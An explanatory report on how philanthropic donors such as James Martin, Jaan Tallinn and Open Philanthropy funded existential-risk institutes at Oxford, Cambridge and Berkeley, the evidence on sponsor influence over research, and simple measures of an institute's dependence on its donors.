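# Donor money, research independence and university reputation in existential-risk research institutes

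## The institutes, their donors and their university hosts

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. The second category includes disasters that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever remove. Some institutions use the term more narrowly. *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, a University of Cambridge web page for prospective donors, defines it as covering only threats to the existence of the entire species. Commonly cited examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and, increasingly since about 2010, advanced artificial intelligence.

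A few small university institutes mainly study these risks. The best known are the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, which works only on AI. Public research funders have paid for some of their work, but their founding money came mainly from a handful of people who had made fortunes in technology.

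### Why ordinary funders held back

In the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024), who spent 18 years there as a researcher, attributes the problem to the preferences of academic funders. They like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious home discipline, and FHI began with none of these. Campos and Schiff point out in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the harms that worry people in this field lie in the future and cannot yet be studied, so researchers get little feedback on whether their work is helping. Grant panels therefore have little to judge by except the applicants' standing, and in 2005 hardly anyone had any standing in the study of human extinction.

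FHI adapted by taking whatever funding it could get. In its first years it had three salaried researchers besides its director, and Sandberg recalls working on less relevant topics just to pay the bills. The first big project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of enhancing human abilities. FHI and a neighbouring ethics centre handled the part on cognition, produced the required "deliverables", and tried to protect some time for the questions they cared about. Sandberg reprints a complaint from inside the institute that chasing academic grants pulled staff towards side topics, which private donors might then hold against them.

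CSER had a similar start. It applied to the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of basic research, to fund a project called "A New Science of Existential Risk". CSER reported that the assessors ranked the bid highly but did not select it in the final round. Strong bids often fail, so this is little evidence of hostility to the subject. The same council later gave FHI €2 million to study decisions under radical uncertainty, though by then FHI's director had written a bestseller and the institute was well known. Public funders were more slow than unwilling to pay for this work, and private donors covered the gap.

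### Three institutes

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, founded FHI in 2005 with three years of funding. It brought philosophers together with computer scientists, mathematicians and economists, and grew to about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of machines far more capable than people, began there as a chapter of a broader book on risk. Campos and Schiff date the institute to 2003, but Sandberg gives 2005, as does *The Future of Humanity Institute*, a page by the Oxford Martin School, the part of Oxford that first funded the institute.

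An institute's academic host is the university, and within it the faculty or school, that employs the institute's staff and holds its money. FHI's host was Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Relations between FHI and the faculty deteriorated badly. In 2021 FHI's largest team left to become the Centre for the Governance of AI. This was a spin-out, in which a research group leaves a university and becomes its own legal body. Oxford closed the rest of FHI on 16 April 2024.

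CSER dates from 2012. Its founders, according to the University of Cambridge's *Ensuring the human race has a long-term future*, were the philosopher Huw Price, the astrophysicist Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a software engineer who had helped to found Skype. FHI also helped through its administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who became CSER's first executive director. Tallinn gave the seed money, and two other private sponsors soon added to it. CSER's list of what those two would pay for in the coming year included grant-writing and fundraising, so some of the early private money went towards raising more.

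By 2019 the centre had a broader funding base. A five-year grant from the Isaac Newton Trust, with matching funds from philanthropists and foundations, funded it until 2024. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes's *Fundraising Success* describes the change as a move from start-up to established part of the landscape. However, CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024) offered the director's job for one year initially, to leave time to make the case for a permanent post. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* records that Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki, took over in March 2025. CSER is still running in 2026, as one of three research centres that make up Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity.

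CHAI is the youngest and most conventionally structured of the three. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, set it up at Berkeley in 2016 with colleagues there and at Cornell and Michigan. CHAI's *About* gives its aim as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", meaning machines that their designers can prove mathematically will act in people's interests. It too is still open, and Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, a news report from November 2026, describes Russell as its director. CHAI's senior members are professors with regular university posts, whereas FHI's researchers had to accept temporary contracts. If the gifts stopped, CHAI would lose postdoctoral researchers and staff, but its professors would still have jobs.

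### The donors

James Martin made money in information technology, wrote more than 100 books, many of them about the future, and lived on a private island in Bermuda. Ough (2025), a journalist who talked to many FHI staff for *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter on the institute, reports that in 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. The money created what is now the Oxford Martin School, and a small part of it created FHI. According to a story told at FHI, Bostrom won Martin over after the university seated them together at a dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point. Martin died in 2013.

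Elon Musk praised *Superintelligence* in public and soon afterwards became a donor. Ough calls his donation the first major funding for technical work on AI safety, and adds that people later used Musk's enthusiasm against the institute. Tallinn's part in CSER was larger and longer-lasting than Musk's, and more unusual because he was a founder as well as the source of the seed money.

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. Good Ventures has no staff, and the couple rely on Open Philanthropy, a separate organisation they helped to found, to research causes and recommend grants. Open Philanthropy began funding work on AI safety in 2015 and later became FHI's most important funder and the launch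 funder of CHAI. In 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving, partly to show that it now serves other donors too. It directed over $1 billion that year, including over $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

A regranter is an organisation that passes on other people's money, so readers of a recipient's work may not be able to see who the original donor was. In 2019, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes thanked the Future of Life Institute, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. Readers would have had to look further to find out whose money was behind each. The donor's identity can matter a good deal, because Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz have all put money into companies that build AI. They therefore have a conflict of interest, meaning a financial or personal stake that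 could affect a judgement, whether or not it does.

### What each side wants

The institutes want time and the freedom to choose their own questions. Bostrom imposed no teaching duties at FHI and, over time, put less and less pressure on staff to publish in the usual journals. Bostrom told Ough that the aim was to let gifted people work "with the smallest possible number of distractions". Money with few conditions made that easier. Sandberg credits Open Philanthropy's unrestricted funding with letting FHI expand in the directions its staff thought most useful.

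When Open Philanthropy funded CHAI's launch, it said it hoped to build up the field of AI safety by drawing in more researchers and, through a centre at a major university, giving the topic a secure place in computer science. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* (2016) gave a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. The forecast doesn't concern any particular finding, which is some reassurance that the donor wasn't dictating conclusions, but the donor's own advisers were to judge the centre's reputation.

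Tuna told Stanford PACS that many of the couple's bets will fail, and that this is acceptable if a few succeed in a big way. Other donors have wanted results sooner. The Martin School, under its director Ian Goldin, expected its institutes to explain how their research could change the world, and it offered to support policy work when they were able to.

A host university wants income that will not embarrass it, and it offers its reputation in return. The University of Cambridge describes CSER's goal as steering a small part of Cambridge's intellectual resources, and of its reputation, towards keeping powerful technology safe. That reputation is much of what a donor to an unfashionable subject cannot get elsewhere, and a university that lends its name to the subject is to some degree lending it to the donor as well. Universities therefore carry out due diligence before accepting a gift, looking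 into the donor's identity, source of wealth, conduct and interests. Many send gifts above a set size or level of risk to a gift acceptance committee, which decides whether to take them.

The aims of institutes, donors and universities can conflict even when nobody behaves badly. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, told Ough that the philosophy faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that could improve the world. A donor who paid for those ideas could be delighted with a year's work that did little for the faculty's standing among philosophers.

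### Gifts, grants and contracts

A gift is money that a donor gives without buying anything in return. The institute may spend an unrestricted gift on anything within its mission, while a restricted gift comes with a stated purpose. Large gifts normally have a gift agreement, a contract that sets out the gift's purpose, how the donor will pay it and what each side may do. Donors can usually expect to hear how the university spent the money, but they have no claim on the researchers' findings.

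A research grant pays for a particular project that researchers propose, often in competition with others. The funder holds them to a budget, a timetable and regular reports. Under a research contract, the payer is a customer that commissions defined work, and the terms may give it rights in the results or an early look at them. Universities define these categories differently.

FHI relied on something like all three kinds of funding. The European enhancement project was a typical grant, with deliverables. The nearest thing to a contract was a collaboration from 2013 to 2016 with Amlin, a reinsurance company. Amlin asked whether the whole insurance industry's reliance on the same few imperfect models of catastrophe could cause a system-wide failure like the financial crisis of 2007–8. The work led to a scoring system for such risk in 2015. Sandberg calls the work useful but not a natural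 fit for FHI, which eventually handed the research on to another Oxford institute. Ough says more bluntly that Amlin's money obliged FHI to do research related to insurance. Nobody alleges that Amlin tried to influence the answers, but it did affect what FHI studied and how some of its staff spent their time.

Labels such as "grant" and "gift" are a poor guide to what a donor can demand, so anyone who needs to know has to read the agreement. Open Philanthropy calls the $5,555,550 that launched CHAI a "grant" and $775,000 to a robotics and AI laboratory at the same university a "gift". Sandberg calls Open Philanthropy's 2018 award to FHI a grant, a donation and unrestricted funding within a few lines.

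The institute seldom owns the money it is given. An institute like FHI or CSER is usually part of its university and has no legal existence of its own, so the university, or a foundation attached to it, accepts the gift and is responsible for it. CHAI's *Donate* gives The UC Berkeley Foundation as the payee for cheques, with the centre's name to go on the memo line. Gifts to CSER go through Cambridge's fundraising office. The host can also limit how fast an institute spends its money. FHI's funds were held in an account within the Faculty of Philosophy, and a large part of the 2018 award went unspent because the faculty restricted hiring.

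Some support bypasses the university. CHAI's *Our People* lists an executive assistant to Russell who works at the centre but is employed by the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an outside charity. Such help is quick and spares the institute much paperwork. But it does not appear in the university's accounts, so an overseer who looks only there will underestimate how much the institute depends on outside supporters.

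### Technology money in universities in 2026

CHAI's launch grant was small compared with what technology donors were giving universities ten years later. In April 2026 the computer company founder Michael Dell and his wife Susan committed $750 million to the University of Texas at Austin, about 135 times CHAI's grant. According to Observer, a New York news site, the money will build a campus around a hospital designed for the use of AI and support scholarships, student housing and the university's supercomputing centre. A month later Mark Stevens, a venture capitalist who sits on the board of the chipmaker Nvidia, and his wife Mary gave the University of Southern California $200 million to spread AI research across its disciplines. Neither gift is meant for work on existential risk.

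AI safety did attract one very large gift that year, in the form of computing power. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, reports that on 15 October Nvidia promised British researchers, including some at Imperial College London, $50 million of computing a year for five years. They will use it over the cloud and, unlike cash, cannot spend it on salaries.

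## How a donor's money can shape research, and the evidence that it does

A donor can affect research without expressing a view on its conclusions. Much of the influence that worries critics comes earlier, when somebody decides which questions to fund and whom to employ, and it doesn't require bad faith. There are five main channels of influence, and each leaves different signs, so evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

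### Five channels and how to recognise them

A donor who pays for one subject but not a related one changes what researchers work on, even if the donor has no opinion about the answers. The sign of this influence is a change in an institute's mix of topics soon after a funder arrives or leaves, with no discovery or event to explain it. FHI's insurance research fits this pattern, since it came with funding from Amlin, which provided a fifth of the institute's income between 2005 and 2016.

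Donors can also shape research by choosing which researchers to support. If a foundation backs people who already share its outlook, the literature can shift without anyone changing their mind. Those researchers publish more and rise to senior posts, where their views carry more weight. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) describes this feedback loop in companies' support for academics. Comparing a researcher's papers from before and after a grant would not detect this effect, because the researcher already held those views. It is more useful to check whether grants and posts keep going to the same small circle, or to people who argued for the donor's position before being funded. Some gift agreements also give the donor a formal say in appointments.

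When people worry about donors, most have in mind open pressure on findings, where a funder asks a researcher to soften, delay or drop a result. Evidence of this usually comes from documents that outsiders seldom see, such as emails, drafts with the funder's edits or contracts that let the funder veto publication. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, a re-examination of industry-funded research on second-hand smoke, points out that researchers can trace the industry's methods only because millions of pages of its internal documents became public. If no such documents have come out, that is only weak evidence that a funder has behaved well.

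Researchers self-censor when they avoid a topic or conclusion because a funder might dislike it, without being asked to. This can happen even when the funder wouldn't have minded. The signs are a difference between what researchers say in private and what they will say under their own names, and sometimes a record of colleagues advising them to cut a passage to protect future grants.

A large donor can also crowd out other funders, who may decide that the field has enough money or that they don't want to be associated with the donor. Evidence of this would be a fall in the amount other funders give, or a funder saying that it stayed away because of the donor. A fall in their share of the total doesn't prove it, because their share falls whenever the large donor gives more and they give the same amount.

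### Evidence from company-sponsored research

The best measurements of how funding affects research come from medicine, because clinical trials are numerous and similar, and their funding is usually declared. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, published the largest summary, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, in 2017. Its reviewers looked for every paper up to early 2015 that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other funding. They found 75 papers, together covering more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

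The reviewers expressed the difference as a risk ratio, which is how often sponsored trials reached a favourable finding divided by how often independently funded trials did. For results that favoured the sponsor's product, the ratio was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 out of 100 independently funded trials favoured a product, one would expect 63 or 64 out of 100 sponsored trials to do so. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence on results, from 25 of the papers, as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions, from 29 papers, as low. Only four papers compared results on harms, too few to support a conclusion.

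Six papers checked whether a study's conclusions agreed with its own results. The two agreed less often in sponsored studies, at 0.83 times the rate in other studies. So some of the bias probably enters when researchers write up mediocre results in flattering terms.

Sponsors' choice of research question is a likelier explanation for the gap than sloppy methods. The reviewers found no difference in how sponsored and other studies assigned patients to treatments, followed them up or selected outcomes to report. The sponsored studies did better on blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers unaware of who is getting which treatment. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, with another of the company's drugs or with a different dose of the same one. A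 company can run such a trial flawlessly and still avoid comparing its drug with a rival's, which is the comparison a doctor most needs.

It may also matter whether the company pays for everything. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor's treatment in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 where industry shared the cost (80%). Perhaps the other funders acted as a check, or perhaps companies pay alone for the trials they feel surest about. The contrast is sharper in nutrition. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which is mainly about AI research on language, cites an analysis of nutrition papers published in 2007. Studies funded entirely by industry were seven times as likely as studies without industry money to report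 favourable rather than unfavourable conclusions.

Researchers have paid less attention to influence on the choice of topics. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018) searched three databases for studies of it in any field and included 36 articles in their scoping review, *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*. A scoping review maps the existing research without combining it into a single estimate. Nineteen articles compared research topics by type of sponsor and showed that companies favour research that leads to something they can sell. Seven others used companies' internal documents to work out the strategies behind this.

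For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of the research projects that food companies sponsored looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of problems such as obesity, and 10% looked at highly processed food. Even if every project reached a sound answer, anyone reading all of them would get the impression that exercise was the bigger issue. Tobacco companies similarly promoted research on asbestos as a cause of lung cancer.

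The evidence on whether funding influences research topics is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several authors who concluded that commercial ties had not significantly skewed academic agendas. It also criticises the case studies, surveys and interviews used on both sides. Researchers who answer a survey may not notice what has influenced their choice of research questions.

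### When the donor has nothing to sell

The figures for sponsored drug trials don't apply directly to existential-risk research, because a drug company profits when a trial favours its drug, while a philanthropist gains no sales from a philosophy paper on human extinction. (The shares that some donors hold in AI companies are a separate problem.) It also isn't clear what a favourable result would be. A donor who worries about AI might welcome a paper that makes the danger look greater, since it justifies the spending, or one that makes the danger look manageable, since it suggests the spending is working.

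*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* gives another reason for caution. Evidence of bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' own financial interests, whereas everyone has beliefs, experiences and professional loyalties. The paper argues that company money is different because it amplifies the interests that match the sponsor's. But a philanthropist's money can also amplify researchers whose beliefs match the philanthropist's.

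The findings about topics and people therefore carry over better than the findings about results. A donor with no product has less reason to bury an inconvenient result, and existential-risk research has no equivalent of the badly chosen comparison drug. But a small field with one large philanthropist may be worse off than medicine in its choice of topics. Drug companies compete, so a firm's rivals have a motive to pay for a trial it avoided. Open Philanthropy had no rival of similar size in existential-risk research, so questions it chose not to fund could easily go unstudied.

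### What studies of AI research have measured

No published study appears to compare the findings of AI safety papers by funding source. Several recent studies of AI research are similar but measure other things.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examines the funders and citations of about 49,800 AI papers. Papers funded by the large technology companies have grown in influence, as measured by citations, while their presence at top conferences has declined. They have also come to cite less of the work that industry didn't fund. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares generative-AI papers by where their authors work. Between 2020 and March 2025, companies produced 1,527 papers that averaged 78 citations, while universities produced 3,578 that averaged 22. The companies' lead was larger in research on safety and reliability. Both studies help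 to show whose work other researchers read, but neither tests whether funding altered a conclusion, and both are about companies rather than donors.

*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) bears more directly on the question about donors. It records 323 dated events involving 129 people and organisations across 18 research directions, from 2005 to June 2026. Money and research attention seldom rose together, and one usually trailed the other by years. This is evidence against the idea that donors' money promptly creates new research topics, though a slower effect would produce much the same pattern.

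*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. They described a close-knit group that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and warned that it could become an intellectual monoculture. Campos and Schiff report the same criticism and attribute the shared outlook partly to the rationalists, an online community devoted to better reasoning whose ideas shaped the field from early on. If so, donors can't be the only cause of that outlook, since they and the researchers were reading the same websites before most of the money arrived. A donor who funds only people from those circles would still make the problem worse.

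A direct test would need a set of papers on the same question and readers who could rate the conclusions without knowing the funder. It would also need many comparable papers that the main donors didn't fund, which may be hard to find.

### The dispute over *Democratising Risk*

Without such a test, the argument has been about individual cases. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp, of CSER, released *Democratising Risk*. They criticised the study of existential risk for lacking a rigorous and safe methodology. They also argued that one school of thought, which they called the techno-utopian approach, dominated the field, and that such risks should be dealt with more democratically.

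Cremer published an account of what had happened beforehand. The paper had gone through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom Cremer and Kemp had picked because they were likely to be sceptical. The two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it and whether doing so would cost them and their institutes money. Some reviewers denied that any single approach dominated the field and, according to Cremer, then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending major funders. Senior scholars had said in private that criticising leading figures in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, could end their chances of grants from its funders, including Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether the fear was justified, but that no field could be free or fair while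 people acted on it. Cremer wanted the big funding bodies to be broken up, whistle-blowers to be protected and money to be set aside for critical work.

The fullest reply came from a former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who disclosed that they were about to start a job at Open Philanthropy. FHI had dozens of researchers and had received a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, and the writer thought it inconceivable that one paper would end those grants. CSER didn't appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so it had no Open Philanthropy money to lose. Open Philanthropy had also funded the work of hundreds of other scholars, some of whom must have disagreed with it in print. The writer had spent a lot of time looking for a documented case of retaliation and had found only vague accusations.

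This is good evidence about how Open Philanthropy treated critics, even allowing for the writer's new job, but it is weaker on other points. The FHI argument concerns whole institutes, whereas a junior researcher worries about the next fellowship or reference. CSER's absence from the database removes one threat, but an institute hoping for a first grant also has a reason to be tactful. FHI's later history doesn't settle the question either, because the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising in 2020.

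Cremer accepted much of the reply. Cremer found the senior scholars' reasons unconvincing, and dealings with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that the fears were wrong. But people with influence over junior researchers' funding and jobs had shared the fears and acted on them, and Cremer asked how the field could prevent that if the funder was behaving well. The two sides now agreed on most of the facts about the funder but still differed over what had happened among the researchers. Outsiders can't check that because Cremer and Kemp didn't name the scholars, to protect people's privacy.

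William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, apologised for the pressure the authors had been under and offered to fund criticism of the movement's ideas. His response was generous and may have reassured some people, but it also left a prominent figure in the movement deciding which critics to support.

### Open Philanthropy and biosecurity

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, had complained in 2019 about a different kind of influence, over which topics get studied. Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, reckless research and deliberate attacks, but Open Philanthropy was mainly interested in events that could kill people on a global scale, which Lentzos considered among the least likely. She argued that its money was taking up much of the field's experienced research capacity and could permanently change how the field thought,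 and that its influence had grown faster than anyone could study it. She was also uneasy that such a powerful player in international health security answered to no government.

In the online discussion that followed, a reader who advised philanthropists professionally, and admitted to the bias, defended the funder. The reader thought Lentzos was treating biosecurity as a fixed pot of money and effort, when she could have asked Open Philanthropy to fund other biosecurity work as well. The reader added that all funders push research in some direction, and that governments tend to neglect global problems and people who aren't yet born. The reader also argued that if the researchers who changed direction were as able as Lentzos said, some of them might have done so because the arguments were good.

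Another reader had talked to biosecurity researchers and become convinced that one funder could strongly influence a field's direction. The researchers were pleased to have a major new source of money but wary of the sudden change in what was easiest to fund, and some established researchers had switched to catastrophic risks. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it supports Lentzos on the facts, and even the funder's defender didn't really deny that the money had changed what people worked on.

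The disagreement is about whether the move was a mistake, which depends partly on how to value unlikely disasters. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills a billion people has the same expected death toll as the certainty of one that kills a million. Someone who reasons this way can accept that the worst outbreaks are improbable and still want most of the money spent on them. Lentzos's case also rests on the factual judgement that terrorists have neither the ability nor much desire to build such weapons. One reader suggested surveying leading people in biosecurity to see whether they welcomed the change. Such a survey would be useful, although by then many of those surveyed would have depended on the funder they were judging.

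### Embarrassment and the main donor

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, the rationalists' main website. In *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode, he claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this had severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a project now had to be obviously safe for the donor's reputation, and that one that was safe but looked odd would be turned down because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. The hosts warned that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined to record its own episode but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end.

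Habryka has a stake in this, since Lightcone was among the organisations that lost out, but part of the claim is on the public record. In June 2024 the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, announced that it would leave a few subjects that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would not take up new ones for now. Discussing *An update from Good Ventures*, Open Philanthropy apologised to the groups affected. It gave the example of research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration. Its staff had wanted to explore the subject, but Good Ventures would not fund it. The topic was therefore closed off by the donors' preferences, not by their advisers' assessment of the research.

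Moskovitz answered critics in the same discussion, saying that "PR risk" was too narrow a description of his reasons. Every grant also caused him stress and used up his energy, attention and political influence, he explained, and he had less of those to spare than money. He felt responsible for what he funded and couldn't know all the recipients. Of the rationalists he wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting them would do good on balance. Habryka called the new policy a blacklist of associations and conclusions. Moskovitz replied that he had tried more precise cuts first and that they hadn't worked.

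Moskovitz also conceded, unusually for a donor, that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He accepted Habryka's reading of how people at Open Philanthropy felt, and wrote that he hadn't intended the effect and would try to reduce it. His concession is some evidence of a chilling effect, but not independent confirmation, because he was relying on Habryka's impressions. When people discussed the podcast a year later, one complained that *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* had reduced Moskovitz's reasons to vanity. Habryka maintained that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad outline and disliked some of its implications.

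Open Philanthropy's staff disputed a more specific accusation, that the organisation wouldn't fund AI policy work even slightly to the right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance there, confirmed that Good Ventures would not fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy. But he said that the limits were vague and much narrower than Habryka had suggested, that his team recommended such projects to other donors, and that the real shortage was of good proposals. He added that outsiders' guesses about why Open Philanthropy had turned something down were usually wrong, and that it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do the work.

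On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider funding research on digital minds, along with a wider range of work on right-of-centre AI policy and "macrostrategy/futurism". The restrictions had lasted about 16 months, long enough for a researcher on a two-year contract to have to find another job.

### Whether one large donor drives others away

Another of Habryka's complaints in the 2024 discussion bears on crowding out. He said that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for the development of Lightspeed Grants, a scheme he had designed so that more donors could fund the field, and had discouraged him over several years from working on it and on the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Another participant found the refusal reasonable, since Tallinn was already giving through the fund and was the natural person to support it. Moskovitz was more sympathetic. He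 regretted the time the field had lost and accepted much of the responsibility. He also thought that the movement had become less attractive to other funders as it expanded into more unusual causes. Open Philanthropy called such heavy reliance on one donor a "structural risk".

These are the impressions of people close to the events, and nobody can count the donors who never came. Some institutions have attracted several large funders at once. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety. At FHI, private money may even have helped to bring in public money, because the European Research Council's grant followed the success of *Superintelligence*.

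### How private gifts widened researchers' freedom

Academic funders, like donors, choose topics and people, and researchers who depend on them learn to avoid what grant panels won't like. Sandberg's account of FHI's early years illustrates this. Between November 2005 and July 2007 the institute produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg thinks a fair amount of this work may have existed to satisfy grants and had little to do with what mattered most. Staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise. The institute couldn't freely choose its staff either, because outside faculty members sat on the appointment panels and candidates needed a record those members could understand.

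The Martin School's money was less restrictive. Bostrom began a book in 2009 and was able to expand its AI chapter into *Superintelligence*. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, when the subject had little academic standing. A conventional project grant would probably not have allowed this, because the applicant would have had to promise a book on one subject and then, five years later, explain to the funder why it was on another.

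Open Philanthropy's unrestricted gifts gave FHI even more freedom. Researchers could set up their own groups with wide autonomy, and a programme that began in 2018 gave young researchers two years to learn and explore before they had to specialise. In its last years, FHI began studying digital minds and the physical limits on what a distant future civilisation could achieve. Open Philanthropy probably would not have asked for that work if it had been dictating the agenda. Sandberg concludes that long-term funding, and funding with fewer restrictions on its subject, is worth more than a large amount of money.

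Without donors, an institute like FHI would realistically have had a smaller programme of work that grant panels already understood, or would not have existed at all. The donors' influence should be judged against those alternatives, and it was much better than either in the years when donors and researchers wanted the same things.

Sandberg, who warns that his history isn't unbiased, describes FHI's main funder as a foundation "aligned with FHI's mission". Nobody knows how much freedom the institute would have kept if their aims had diverged. Two months after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Good Ventures didn't plan to fund research on digital minds, one of the institute's last subjects. An unrestricted gift lets researchers choose their questions until the money runs out, but to get more they have to persuade the donor that the work was worthwhile.

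## Measuring how much an institute depends on its donors

Anyone overseeing an institute needs to know how much of its income comes from one donor and how long it could continue if that donor left. Three simple figures provide most of this information. They measure how exposed an institute is to a donor's decisions, but a very exposed institute can still produce honest findings.

### The three measures

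Donor concentration is the share of an institute's income that comes from its largest donors. The simplest measure of it is the largest donor's share, which is the amount that donor gave divided by the institute's total income over the same period.

The concentration index takes every donor into account. To calculate it, write each donor's share as a decimal, square it and add up the squares:

index = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

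The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, can also measure how far an institute depends on a few donors. It is the sum of the squares of each donor's share of the institute's funding. An institute with a single donor scores 1, and one with ten equal donors scores 0.1. Dividing 1 by the index gives the equivalent number of equal donors, so an index of 0.25 is equivalent to having four equal donors.

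Unlike the largest share, the index reflects how the rest of the money is divided. If an institute gets half its money from one foundation and half from one company, the index is 0.5. If the second half instead comes from fifty people who each give 1% of the total, the index is about 0.26, and only the foundation's departure would do much damage.

Months of survival measures how long the institute could last without its largest donor. If R is the institute's unrestricted reserves, S its yearly spending and O its yearly income from everyone else, then:

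months = 12 × R ÷ (S − O)

Restricted money doesn't belong in R, because a grant for research on insurance can't pay someone who works on AI.

### FHI before Open Philanthropy

Sandberg divides FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 into 60% from the Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors. The index is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44, equivalent to about 2.3 equal donors. This treats the private donors as a single donor. With very many of them, the index would have been close to 0.40.

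The percentages are based on £1.3 million from the Martin School between 2006 and 2012, another £1.2 million from it between 2012 and 2014 for a programme on future technology, £0.9 million from Amlin and £985,000 from individuals. These sums total about £4.4 million and give an index of 0.42, so rounding the percentages makes little difference.

Sandberg's list also contains no competitive grants, which matters more. It leaves out the European enhancement project and two 2015 awards, from the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, a charity based in Boston. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017), a grant page that FHI's staff checked, the institute's income was about £1 million a year by then, mostly from academic grants. Sandberg's list averages only about £400,000 a year. Both figures could be right if FHI's income had grown quickly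 and Sandberg was counting only donors and Amlin. In that case 0.44 overstates FHI's dependence in the last years of the period. Adding the two 2015 awards lowers the Martin School's share to 36% and the index to about 0.23.

### FHI with Open Philanthropy

The later awards were in dollars, euros and pounds. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the largest of the Future of Life Institute's grants as £1 million, and the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* gives it as $1.5 million. At that rate of $1.50 to the pound, the $1.8 million that FHI's researchers received from the Future of Life Institute was worth £1.2 million. The European Research Council's €2 million was worth about £1.4 million, at roughly 72 pence to the euro. Open Philanthropy made its two main awards in pounds, giving £1.6 million in 2017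 and promising up to £13.3 million in 2018, of which it committed £6 million at the start, as the Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) records.

Open Philanthropy accounts for £14.9 million of the full £17.5 million, or 85%. The European Research Council accounts for 8% and the Future of Life Institute for 7%. Adding the squares of the unrounded shares (0.725 + 0.006 + 0.005) gives an index of about 0.74. Counting only the committed money, Open Philanthropy accounts for £7.6 million of £10.2 million, or 75%, and the index is 0.59.

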